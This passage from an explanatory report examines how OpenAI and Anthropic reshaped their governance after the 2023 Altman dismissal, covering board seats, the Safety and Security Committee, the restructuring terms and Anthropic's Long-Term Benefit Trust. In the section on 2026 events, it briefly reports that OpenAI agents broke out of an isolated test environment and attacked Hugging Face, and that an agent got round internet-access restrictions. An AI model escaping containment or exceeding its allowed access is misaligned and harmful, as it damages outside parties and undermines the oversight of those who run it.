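On the other hand, a listed company's share price would react within minutes of a dismissal. OpenAI's staff had to guess how Altman's removal would affect the tender offer, whereas employees and outside shareholders of a listed lab would see the loss immediately. Unvested shares would still tie employees to the company, and in a fast-growing lab these may be worth more than any shares they have sold. The board would also have to make a prompt statement to investors, which might have helped the directors in 2023.

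The riskiest time is probably the first few months after a company goes public. Companies usually agree with their banks that insiders will not sell shares for a period, often about six months. During that time, employees know exactly what their shares are worth but cannot sell them. If the board dismissed the chief executive then, employees would be in much the same position as OpenAI's were in November 2023, but they would know more precisely what they could lose.

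## What did OpenAI change after the crisis?

OpenAI rebuilt its board within months of the crisis and its corporate structure two years later. In 2024 it appointed new directors and adopted new rules, mostly in response to complaints about how the old board had behaved. The 2025 restructuring began because investors wanted better terms, and two state attorneys general eventually set conditions on it.

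### The new directors

Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo were the only directors until March 2024. On the day it published the WilmerHale summary, OpenAI announced three more: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who had run the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation and sat on the board of the drug company Pfizer; Nicole Seligman, who had been Sony's general counsel and president of Sony Entertainment; and Fidji Simo, chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. Altman rejoined the board at the same time.

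These appointments addressed the legitimacy reading's concern about competence. They did not address accountability, because the directors still elected one another, and Taylor and Summers owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back. For anyone who thought the old board was too weak, the change was arguably a step backwards, because Toner and Sutskever had both worked on the risks of AI and none of the March appointees had a background in that area.

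Some of that expertise came later, when Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the US National Security Agency, joined the board. A June 2026 copy of OpenAI's *Our structure* lists eight directors: Taylor, D'Angelo, Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman, Kolter, Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Altman. Summers and Simo had left by then. David Vélez and Robin Vince joined in July. Both run companies that OpenAI profiles on its website as customers, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and former OpenAI staff that monitors the company's promises.

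In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board. While working at OpenAI, he had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies whether AI models could threaten their makers. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His appointment gives some support to the weak-board reading, since he can question the company's technical claims himself. But he joined nearly three years after the crisis and weeks after a serious safety incident, and the incident is the more likely cause.

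### New rules and Microsoft's seat

In March 2024 the board adopted governance guidelines, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. It also added committees, including a Mission & Strategy committee that was to focus on carrying out OpenAI's mission.

The anonymous hotline helps with a weakness of the old board, which had learned about Altman's alleged conduct from two executives who worked under him. It lets other staff reach the directors without taking the same risk. Staff may not have fully trusted it in 2024, because OpenAI still had exit agreements that put former employees' equity at risk when the hotline opened.

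The conflict-of-interest policy addresses the complaint about Altman's ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund. But the announcement did not mention how a future board should investigate a chief executive, who would take over in an emergency, or when directors would have to give their reasons. Critics had mainly faulted the dismissal on these points.

Microsoft's non-voting observer could attend board meetings, which addressed the company's complaint that the board kept it uninformed and made another surprise like that of 17 November less likely. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, saying that the new board had made enough progress for it to do without one. The stronger reason was probably that competition regulators in the United States and Europe were examining its partnership with OpenAI. Microsoft lost little influence by giving up the seat, since its power in 2023 had never depended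 on one.

### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI created a committee in May 2024 to make recommendations on critical safety and security decisions, according to jeanne-s (2026), a personal blog post on the governance of OpenAI and Anthropic. Its members were Taylor, D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman, the chief executive, who was therefore helping to oversee the safety of his own company's products. In September 2024 the board made it an independent oversight committee with the authority to delay a release. Altman left, Kolter became chair, and the other members were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. Christiano joined in 2026.

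Of OpenAI's changes, the committee's power to delay a model best addresses the view that the board was too weak. The old directors had one powerful tool, dismissing the chief executive, and using it turned a dispute about oversight into a fight over a popular leader. Delaying a model is much less drastic. Few employees would resign over a postponed release, and Microsoft would be unlikely to offer to hire them all. The crisis probably did not lead directly to the committee, though. OpenAI announced the committee in the same month that Sutskever left and the company disbanded the Superalignment team, when outsiders were asking who at OpenAI still worked on long-term safety.

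Kolter gave the best public evidence of how the committee works when he testified in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026. He said that it had formally asked for a delay twice and had held up other models by requesting more information before its final review. When asked, he said it had met no resistance. He was under oath, but he also chairs the committee and had reason to present it as effective. He did not disclose which models it had delayed or for how long, so the delays may have had little effect on OpenAI. Even so, directors held up releases and nobody forced them to back down, which suggests that OpenAI's board can enforce limited decisions, even if it could not keep Altman from returning after it dismissed him.

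### The plan to end the nonprofit's control

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would hire its own staff and do charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have been a minority shareholder with no special power over the company.

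SoftBank and other investors wanted ordinary shares without a cap on profits. Some may also have wanted to be rid of a board that had nearly wiped out their stakes in 2023. In that case the plan would, in a sense, reflect a lesson investors drew from the crisis, but there is much better evidence for the financial motive.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review before the announcement, on 9 October 2024, after news reports of the plan, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's intended beneficiaries, which for OpenAI are all of humanity. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who supervises charitable assets held in his state, worked with her.

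Opposition grew in the spring of 2025. On 9 April a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's lawyers wrote in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition "advances serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus. Twelve former employees also filed their court brief that April.

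Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* made the central legal argument against giving up nonprofit control. It said that OpenAI's charitable purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, which is different from building AGI. The nonprofit pursued that purpose by controlling the business, so giving up control would breach the directors' duty to the public, even if the company built AGI faster as a result. The text of OpenAI's founding documents strongly supports this argument. In practice, though, a nonprofit that controls a lab too poor to compete may also fail to influence how anyone builds AGI. OpenAI cited much the same concern in 2019 to justify its first for-profit company.

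On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by attorneys general Jennings and Bonta. The department has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because both could have taken OpenAI to court, and no other opponent had comparable power.

Not For Private Gain objected in a further letter that "control" could mean little more than choosing the directors of a company whose directors no longer had to put the mission first. The old for-profit company's operating agreement had put the mission above profit, whereas a PBC's directors only have to balance the two. The final terms partly met this objection. The table below draws on Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), which compares the old structure, the December plan and the final terms.

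| | 2019 to October 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since 28 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's power over the business | Direct control | A minority shareholder's votes | Appoints directors, can remove them, and has a say over safety decisions |
| Nonprofit's special right to govern AGI | Yes | No | No |
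| Nonprofit's financial stake | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profits above investors' caps | Reportedly about $30bn | 26%, worth about $130bn, plus a warrant |

### What the attorneys general required

The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for commitments from OpenAI, 20 by Not For Private Gain's count. California's attorney general signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI on 27 October (California Attorney General, 2025), and Delaware's announced separate terms the next day.

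The most important commitment is that on safety and security issues, the directors of OpenAI Group PBC, as the business is now called, must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. If delaying a model for more tests would cost $1bn in sales, an ordinary PBC's directors could weigh that loss against the risk to the public, but OpenAI's directors must ignore the loss. On everything else, from lobbying to prices, they may balance the mission against profit. OpenAI has not explained publicly where it draws the line between the two kinds of decision, so it is unclear how much the commitment restricts the directors.

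The Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the nonprofit, and its chair may not be a director of the PBC. Under the memorandum, the two organisations must sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. The committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Kolter may observe all PBC board and committee meetings, and he must receive all information the PBC directors get, plus anything further they get on safety.

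This partly solves the old board's information problem, but what Kolter receives still depends on what managers choose to send the directors. A more useful clause gives the nonprofit free access to the company's research, models and employees. If the two sides disagree about what the nonprofit reasonably needs, the nonprofit's board decides. On paper, the committee could therefore ask for its own engineers. As of early September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that anyone worked full-time on overseeing the company. The nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only in March and still had no chief executive.

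Other commitments make the directors answerable to someone outside:

- The PBC has to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Not For Private Gain expected the first by late October 2026.
- Members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet California's attorney general twice a year, and senior PBC staff every quarter.
- The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission or a reduction in its own special rights. The attorney general can hire experts to review such a change at the nonprofit's expense.
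- Disputes over the memorandum go to a court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

These terms address the legitimacy reading better than anything OpenAI did by itself. In 2023 the attorneys general could already sue the directors, but they had no regular contact with them and no specific promises to enforce. Outsiders can read this lesson into the terms, but neither the memorandum nor Delaware's announcement mentions the dismissal, and there is no sign that Jennings and Bonta set out to apply the lesson. The attorneys general get advance notice of changes but no veto, so to stop a change they would probably still have to go to court. Both officials are elected, and their successors may care less.

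A stock market listing will test the agreements. OpenAI filed for one confidentially in June 2026 but had not set a date (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to create new shares that can vote in director elections, with a narrow exception for one existing class of stock, so new investors can't simply buy the power to choose the board. But the nonprofit's directors may give up its special shares, and nearly all of those directors also sit on the company's board.

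### What the Foundation owns

In November 2023 the nonprofit reportedly held about 2% of the business, worth about $1.7bn at the $86bn valuation investors were then discussing. The nonprofit also had a right to all profits above the investors' caps, which would have been worth little unless OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable.

The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, received 26% of the PBC in October 2025, worth about $130bn at a valuation of $500bn. By September 2026 Not For Private Gain put the stake at close to $200bn. The Foundation gave up the profits above the caps in exchange for a warrant, which gives it more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. If the company issued no new shares, that would mean a valuation of over $5tn. The further the price rises beyond tenfold, the more shares the Foundation gets.

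It is hard to judge whether this exchange was fair, because OpenAI has not disclosed the size of the warrant or all the profit caps it replaced. The Foundation is far better off than before if OpenAI becomes an ordinary very large company, but it may have given up most of the profits if AGI produces them on the scale the caps were meant for.

The new stake also changes the directors' position in a dispute. One of the old directors could argue that destroying OpenAI might be consistent with the mission, partly because the nonprofit owned so little of it. A director who said so today would be proposing to destroy a charitable endowment of almost $200bn. Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the warrant rewards speed, which might bias the Safety and Security Committee when it decides whether to hold back a model.

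### Nearly the same people on both boards

The Foundation alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them at any time. When the restructuring closed, every Foundation director except Kolter also became a director of the PBC. OpenAI said this was "to avoid fragmented governance".

The overlap between the two boards makes it hard to see who would use the Foundation's power. The directors would have to recognize, in their role at the charity, that they were doing a poor job as directors of the company, and then remove themselves. They must attend yearly training on their separate duties, but the PBC's own compliance chief and outside lawyers run it.

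The restructuring left the Foundation with the same directors as the company it is supposed to control. That is a better criticism than the one Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen made to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because nothing showed that it had ever made the business follow its values. His claim is too strong as history, because the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive in 2023, however badly that went, and Kolter has since described two formal delays.

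The Foundation's voting rights may also have been meant to prevent a takeover. In February 2025, according to a *Financial Times* report that Not For Private Gain cites, OpenAI was considering special votes for the nonprofit as a defence against a hostile bid by Elon Musk. Such votes also protect the sitting directors from shareholders, whether or not those directors care about the mission.

OpenAI had a year from the restructuring to have a second Foundation director who did not sit on the PBC board. Christiano looks like the obvious candidate, since he described his post as a seat on the nonprofit board. He would meet Delaware's condition, which requires two directors who do not serve on both boards. California's condition requires "at least one current NFP director" in addition to Kolter. Read literally, that means someone who was already on the nonprofit's board in October 2025, although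 Bonta would have little reason to insist on that reading.

The attorneys general also required a majority of the PBC board's directors to be independent. The board itself decides who qualifies. Altman is the only employee on the board, but Not For Private Gain argues that most of the directors have business ties to OpenAI or interests in the sector.

### Who could dismiss Altman today?

The board of OpenAI Group PBC could dismiss CEO Sam Altman only if two-thirds of the directors who are not employees voted for it. In 2023, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports the new threshold from documents that David Schizer, a Columbia law professor and Musk's expert witness, discussed at the trial. Shopifreaks is an e-commerce newsletter, which is a weak source for such an important rule. It also makes at least one mistake,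 reporting that Altman needed only two allies to keep his job. In May 2026 the PBC had six directors who were not employees, so four votes could dismiss him and he needed three allies to prevent it.

That month, the two-thirds rule was no stricter than a simple majority rule that let Altman vote for himself. With seven directors including him, either rule required his opponents to win four of the other six votes. The two-thirds rule became stricter once Vélez and Vince joined. If nobody has left, there are now eight outside directors, and six of them must agree, compared with five under a simple majority.

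The Foundation's board could get around the rule by voting to remove PBC directors and appointing others, who could then dismiss Altman. With Christiano the Foundation has eleven directors, again if nobody has left, so a majority is six. Kolter and Christiano could vote there, though not at the PBC, and would need only four of the eight outside directors who sit on both boards to join them. This is an inference from the published terms, and the Foundation's current bylaws may set a higher threshold. This route resembles the reconstruction of November 2023, in which the directors first removed the people who would have objected.

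Several things would stand in the way:

Every current director except D'Angelo joined after Altman's reinstatement, and the board publicly backed Altman in 2024. The current directors are less likely than the old ones to want to remove him.

On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission. Firing a CEO for dishonesty or poor management may fall outside that rule, in which case they would also have to consider shareholders' interests. Since WilmerHale found no product-safety motive for Altman's firing in 2023, the same decision, made for the same reasons, would be harder to defend legally today.

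Under the PBC's certificate of incorporation, shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If the Foundation voted its 26% against removal, the other shareholders would need about 90% of the remaining votes, which they could not reach without Microsoft, which held roughly 27%. The Foundation would also choose the replacements. These rules make it slow and difficult for shareholders to retaliate against directors, which is an improvement on the weak-board problem.

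Employees now hold ordinary shares with no cap on their value, so they have more to lose from a collapse than in 2023. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, but that OpenAI agreed to buy another $250bn of Microsoft's services. Microsoft's licence also no longer excludes AGI, so the board has lost its only bargaining tool with Microsoft.

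The board can still dismiss Altman, though the threshold is somewhat higher. Its practical power to do so is probably little greater than it was. A board would do better than the old one did if it published its reasons and found a successor before dismissing him, but OpenAI has not publicly committed its directors to doing either.

### The committee in the events of 2026

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment that was supposed to be isolated and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain's review lists the decisions before the attack. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later.

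The committee's authority covers "model development and deployment", which includes decisions like these even though no release was involved. It is not public whether the committee knew about them at the time. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee its investigation.

OpenAI then held back its own work several times. In August it paused some training as its new model Astra approached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. In late September it paused training and much other work on its most capable models after an agent got round restrictions on internet access (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). OpenAI also reportedly shelved the release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal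 safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

No known public document describes the committee's part in the pauses or the shelved release. The committee had the authority to halt the release and may have done so. Altman and his executives could also have made all these decisions without it, and they had commercial reasons to be careful after the summer's publicity. Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by 11 September, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news item relaying a TechCrunch report.

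If the committee stopped a finished model against management's wishes, the Foundation's control works when it is most needed. If the committee was only told about the decision, the restraint came from the executives, who could relax it later. Taylor's testimony in May points slightly towards the second possibility, because he described the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

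### The verdict in Musk v. Altman

Musk, who had given OpenAI about $44m between 2016 and 2020, accused the company and its leaders of abandoning the charitable purpose of his donations. By April 2026 he was asking the court to send any damages to OpenAI's charity and to remove Altman from the board. On 18 May 2026 the jury found that he had sued too late.

The verdict rested on a time limit, so the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises to donors, whether the restructuring was good for the charity, or whether Altman had misled the directors who dismissed him. The verdict also does not bind the attorneys general. Bonta had declined to join Musk's case, and he reserved all his rights in the memorandum.

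Few other people could bring the question back to court. As jeanne-s explains, only shareholders with a substantial holding can sue a PBC for neglecting its public purpose, and they have the least financial reason to do so. The threshold is 2% of the shares, or $2m worth if the company is listed, so a stock market listing would let many more investors sue OpenAI over its mission. The public, which OpenAI exists to benefit, would still depend on Bonta and Jennings.

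## How does Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust work, and what has it done?

Anthropic, the lab that OpenAI's directors approached about a merger in November 2023, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) whose trustees elect and remove a majority of the company's directors and have no claim on its profits. The Trust predates the OpenAI crisis, so it was not a lesson drawn from it. According to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025), Dario Amodei and six colleagues left OpenAI over disagreements about AI safety, and Amodei co-founded Anthropic in February 2021. The investment documents for Anthropic's first main funding round that year already provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* announced the finished version in September 2023, two months before Altman's dismissal.

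### What the founders had seen at OpenAI

TIME reported in May 2024 that Amodei wrote most of OpenAI's Charter. He later found that the 2019 deal with Microsoft gave Microsoft a veto over the Charter's "merge and assist" promise. This may be why Anthropic wrote the Trust's power into its certificate of incorporation, as rights attached to shares, although no founder has publicly made that connection.

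TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity (And Its Own Untraditional Board)* reported that the founders knew the pitfalls of OpenAI's nonprofit board, so they created a conventional board responsible to shareholders and a separate body to choose some of its members. TheWrap and TIME both wrote after the crisis, when Anthropic had good reason to seem far-sighted. The law professor Gillian Hadfield, a former policy adviser to OpenAI, talked to Anthropic while it was designing the Trust. "Stability is a key," she told TheWrap. "They don't want their company to fall apart." She was also speaking with hindsight, but about conversations that took place before November 2023.

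In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic made an economic argument for the trust and did not mention OpenAI. Customers, workers and suppliers can refuse a bad deal or ask for better terms, but members of the public who would suffer from an AI disaster cannot. Anthropic argued that the larger these effects on outsiders, the worse it is for directors to answer only to shareholders.

Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, so its directors could legally give up some profit for safety. Brian Israel, its general counsel, told TIME that this gave the board "a flexibility, not a mandate", and that he knew of no way for the public to sue directors who neglected the mission. Only shareholders could elect, remove or sue directors. To address this, Anthropic created a new kind of shareholder with no financial interest in the company.

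### The terms of 2023

In an ordinary trust, trustees manage property for named beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees misuse it. Delaware also allows a "purpose trust", which serves a stated aim and has no beneficiaries. Anthropic chose this form and gave the Trust the company's own purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. The trustees must therefore see that the company balances its stockholders' financial interests with its mission.

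A purpose trust has no beneficiaries, so someone else has to be able to enforce it. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped design the Trust for Anthropic, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the company can enforce it, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that shareholders might sue trustees who damaged the company, but would be unlikely to sue trustees who let it take profitable risks.

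The Trust has five voting trustees, who may have no financial interest in Anthropic, and a Delaware institution with narrow administrative powers that keeps it under Delaware law. Anthropic's board chose the first five voting trustees after a year-long search. The trustees elect their own successors for one-year terms, but must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive. The OpenAI nonprofit's directors also chose one another, so the legitimacy reading's complaint about self-appointed guardians applies to the Trust too. But Anthropic's trustees don't run the company. They choose directors, who share the board with directors chosen by shareholders.

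Anthropic created a special class of stock, Class T, for the Trust when its Series C funding round closed in May 2023. The stock gives the Trust the power to elect and remove a set number of directors, and at first it had very little financial value. The Trust held 1,000 Class T shares until September 2026, when Anthropic combined them into one. In 2023 the company also created a board seat for investors in its Series C and later rounds. OpenAI's investors had no such seat.

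The Trust could at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, and finally three. Under the company's certificate of incorporation, the Trust would gain the third seat on 24 May 2027 or eight months after Anthropic had raised a total of $6bn, whichever came first. Anthropic said it phased in the seats because young companies work best with few people to satisfy, and because it wanted time to correct an experimental design.

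Anthropic raised the money much faster than the schedule assumed. According to Israel and the incorporation documents that TIME reviewed, the Trust was due its second seat in July 2024 and its third in November 2024. The third seat was due eight months after Anthropic passed $6bn, so it must have reached that total around March 2024. Most of the $7bn it raised in the year to May 2024 came from Amazon and Google. Their investment therefore entitled the Trust to a majority two and a half years before the final deadline.

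**Notice and information.** Anthropic must tell the trustees in advance about certain actions that could significantly change the company. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, cites two examples from the certificate, transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. The trustees can also ask the company for any information or resources reasonably suited to their purpose. Anthropic may refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential data or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. A written right like this could have helped the old OpenAI board check what Altman was telling it, though the trustees still have to know what to ask for.

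Under the published 2023 terms, receiving notice of a decision did not give the trustees a veto. They could block a decision only by persuading or replacing the directors they elect. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes the Trust more broadly as able to block important decisions.

The trustees and stockholders can jointly amend the Trust's powers. Until the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, the trustees and the company's directors could also do so. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic calls this a "failsafe" and designed the required share to rise as the Trust's power grew.

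The effect of the failsafe depends on the size of the supermajority and on who owns the stock. If the rule required 80%, for example, founders and employees who supported the Trust could protect it from Amazon and Google only if they together held more than 20%. On the weak-board reading, the failsafe is the most important clause because it gives investors a lawful way to override the Trust, whereas OpenAI's investors could defeat their board only through pressure.

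### "Can't happen to us"

On the weekend of Altman's dismissal, Anthropic's investors and clients kept asking Israel whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. According to TIME, he told them all that it "can't happen to us". Amodei later said the crisis made him feel that Anthropic's structure "was the right approach", with checks and balances that made such an event "much harder".

An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap that the Trust "could not remove the CEO or President" and would not be able to terminate employees even after it had appointed three of the five directors. That is accurate, but a company's board hires and dismisses its chief executive, and the Trust would in time choose most of the board. Trustees who wanted Amodei removed could therefore elect directors who agreed with them.

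In November 2023 the risk was very small because the Trust was entitled to one of five board seats and had not yet filled it. Israel's answer was therefore sound at the time, though more because the Trust had little power than because of its design. Hadfield was more cautious, answering "Yes, I think we could" when asked whether something similar could happen at Anthropic.

Some investors seem to have wanted the Trust. Paul Rubillo, who invested in the Series C round, told TheWrap that he saw "some level of security" in it. The crisis also helped Anthropic commercially, because companies that had built their products entirely on OpenAI's GPT-4 began looking for a second supplier.

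Anthropic is not known to have changed the Trust's terms because of the crisis. The company kept the schedule it had set in May 2023, and Amodei saw the crisis as confirming a decision he had already made. Although the crisis gave Anthropic an argument for its design, there is little sign that the company drew a lesson from it.

### The trustees who came and went

The first trustees were Jason Matheny, chief executive of the research institute RAND; Kanika Bahl, who ran the development charity Evidence Action; Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who became chair; Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center; and Zach Robinson, interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US. Several had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and has taken a strong interest in risks from AI.

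Matheny left in December 2023. Christiano resigned before becoming head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute in April 2024. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* found that two trustees had left without successors, leaving the Trust with three of its five members. These vacancies came just as the Trust was about to gain its second and third board seats.

The foreign-policy specialist Richard Fontaine later joined. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, became a trustee in January 2026, and Anthropic published a farewell from Robinson alongside the announcement. In July 2026 the trustees appointed Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis. Anthropic said the trust "works to hold Anthropic to its mission". Asianet Newsable reported that Bernanke joined Shah, Fontaine and Cuéllar, and that a fifth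 trustee had yet to join.

Shah was the only original trustee left after less than three years. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites research suggesting that foundation-owned companies do best when the foundation's directors think of themselves as owners, and expresses doubt that trustees on one-year terms will do so. Shah's continued service shows that the terms can be renewed, but the other original trustees' departures support that doubt.

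The four trustees in July 2026 had expertise in public health, foreign policy, law and economics, but none was a technical AI researcher, as Christiano had been. OpenAI's board appointments of March 2024 had left a similar gap. Anthropic was already preparing to go public when Bernanke joined, so it had reason to want trustees whom investors would recognise. His expertise is also relevant because the company expects AI to disrupt employment. But trustees who cannot assess a safety claim themselves will depend on Anthropic's staff, or on outside experts they think to consult, to explain it.

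### Directors elected late

Electing directors is the only power that the Trust has visibly used, and it has used it slowly.

| When the Trust became entitled to a seat | Directors it had elected by then | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 2023: one of five | None | Jay Kreps joined in May 2024 |
| July 2024: two of five | Kreps | Reed Hastings joined in May 2025 |
| November 2024: three of five | Kreps | Still one seat short after Hastings joined |
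| By October 2026: four of seven | Kreps (since resigned), Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan | Kreps's seat was vacant on 7 October |

Kreps was co-founder and chief executive of the data company Confluent. Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, had served on the boards of Facebook and Microsoft. He had also given $50m to Bowdoin College for research on AI and humanity, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix’s Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025). Shah said the Trust chose Hastings for his leadership experience, his philanthropy and his commitment to dealing with AI's effects on society.

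Narasimhan is chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic emphasised that he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines. His experience with regulators who can refuse a product is useful for the director of a lab that has to decide when a model is safe to release. Liddell was an official in Donald Trump's White House. Anthropic did not say in its announcement who had elected him, but loops infers that the Trust did, because the other seats were taken.

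Kreps resigned in May 2026, and loops presumes the reason was a conflict of interest. His departure left six directors, three of them elected by the Trust. The other three were Dario and Daniela Amodei, elected by the common shareholders, and Yasmin Razavi, elected by the investors. Under the certificate, the chief executive breaks a tie unless he has a conflict of interest.

If the Trust's three directors wanted to hold back a model and the other three wanted to release it, Dario Amodei's tie-breaking vote would release it. If the Trust's fourth seat were filled, its directors would win four to three. The Trust exists for rare splits like this, though nothing public suggests that one has happened.

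The Trust's nominees could have outnumbered the other directors only while Kreps, Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan all served together, which ended in May 2026 at the latest. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its listing, says that the Trust's directors will make up a majority of the "authorized" members of the board, meaning a majority of all seats, including empty ones.

No one has publicly explained the delays. Good candidates may have been hard to find, since they need to understand the company without having conflicting business ties, and being short two members would have made the Trust's search harder. The trustees may also have been content with the board as it was. The Trust took much longer to fill its seats than the certificate allowed for, and the shareholders' directors ran Anthropic in the meantime.

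### Influence on policy

In 2023 Anthropic said it expected the Trust to concentrate on extreme events and not to intervene in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. For example, it said the Trust could ensure that leaders had reason to evaluate future models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of prioritizing being first to market over everything else. By 2026 Anthropic said the Trust also advised the board and management on the benefits and risks of AI.

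The Trust has a more definite role in the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's published rules on the safeguards it needs before it develops or releases more capable models. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the trustees. Under the version in force in 2025, the trustees also received the company's reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before the company released it. This gave them regular information about safety, which the OpenAI directors of 2023 seem to have lacked. Unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, the trustees could not delay a release.

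Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic had created the Trust for a situation close to this one, in which a commitment to safety conflicted with the race against other labs.

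The trustees' advice is not public. They may have agreed with the change, since a pause by one lab does little good if less careful rivals carry on. They may have objected and lost the argument, or the consultation may have been a formality. The board that approved the policy answered partly to them, and they had been entitled to elect a majority of its members for fifteen months. If they were strongly opposed, they did not use that power to stop the change.

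The evidence about OpenAI's committee is better, because Kolter testified to two formal delays. No trustee is known to have described a comparable case at Anthropic. The Trust may have had considerable influence in private, and directors may behave differently because they know trustees can remove them. But the only result outsiders can confirm is a list of directors. Two of them, Narasimhan and Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

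### What Anthropic has kept private

Anyone can order Anthropic's certificate of incorporation from the state of Delaware. AI Lab Watch did so in 2024, and its post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* gave the voting thresholds for changing the Trust but little else that was new and important. Outsiders still could not see the Trust Agreement, which contains the trustees' duties and the rules for replacing trustees. This caused suspicion, as shown by the title of one online critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*.

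The September 2026 certificate, loops found, allows Class T stock to become ordinary stock only with the Trust's consent and has no provision for other shareholders to override the trustees. If shareholders still had that failsafe, it had to be in the unpublished Trust Agreement, so the public could not tell how many shareholders it would take to end the Trust.

The certificate also refers to a Voting Agreement, to which the Trust appears to be a party. Such agreements commonly commit shareholders to vote for particular candidates, so this one could limit the trustees' choice of directors, though it could equally be routine. loops called on Anthropic to publish both agreements and thought the stock market listing might make them public. On 22 October 2026, four days before Anthropic filed its prospectus, the *Wall Street Journal* article in Bilanz still described the Trust's terms as undisclosed.

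## Who controls Anthropic since its 2026 stock market listing?

The Trust's governing agreement stayed private until 26 October 2026, when Anthropic publicly filed to list its shares on the Nasdaq. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, counts 33 exhibits in the filing, including five charter and bylaw documents and the trust and founder agreements. The shares began trading in November. Since then the Trust and the seven co-founders have shared control of the company, and people who buy shares on the exchange cannot outvote either group. The Trust elects a majority of the directors, and the co-founders, voting together, decide nearly everything else that goes to shareholders.

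### Five classes of shares

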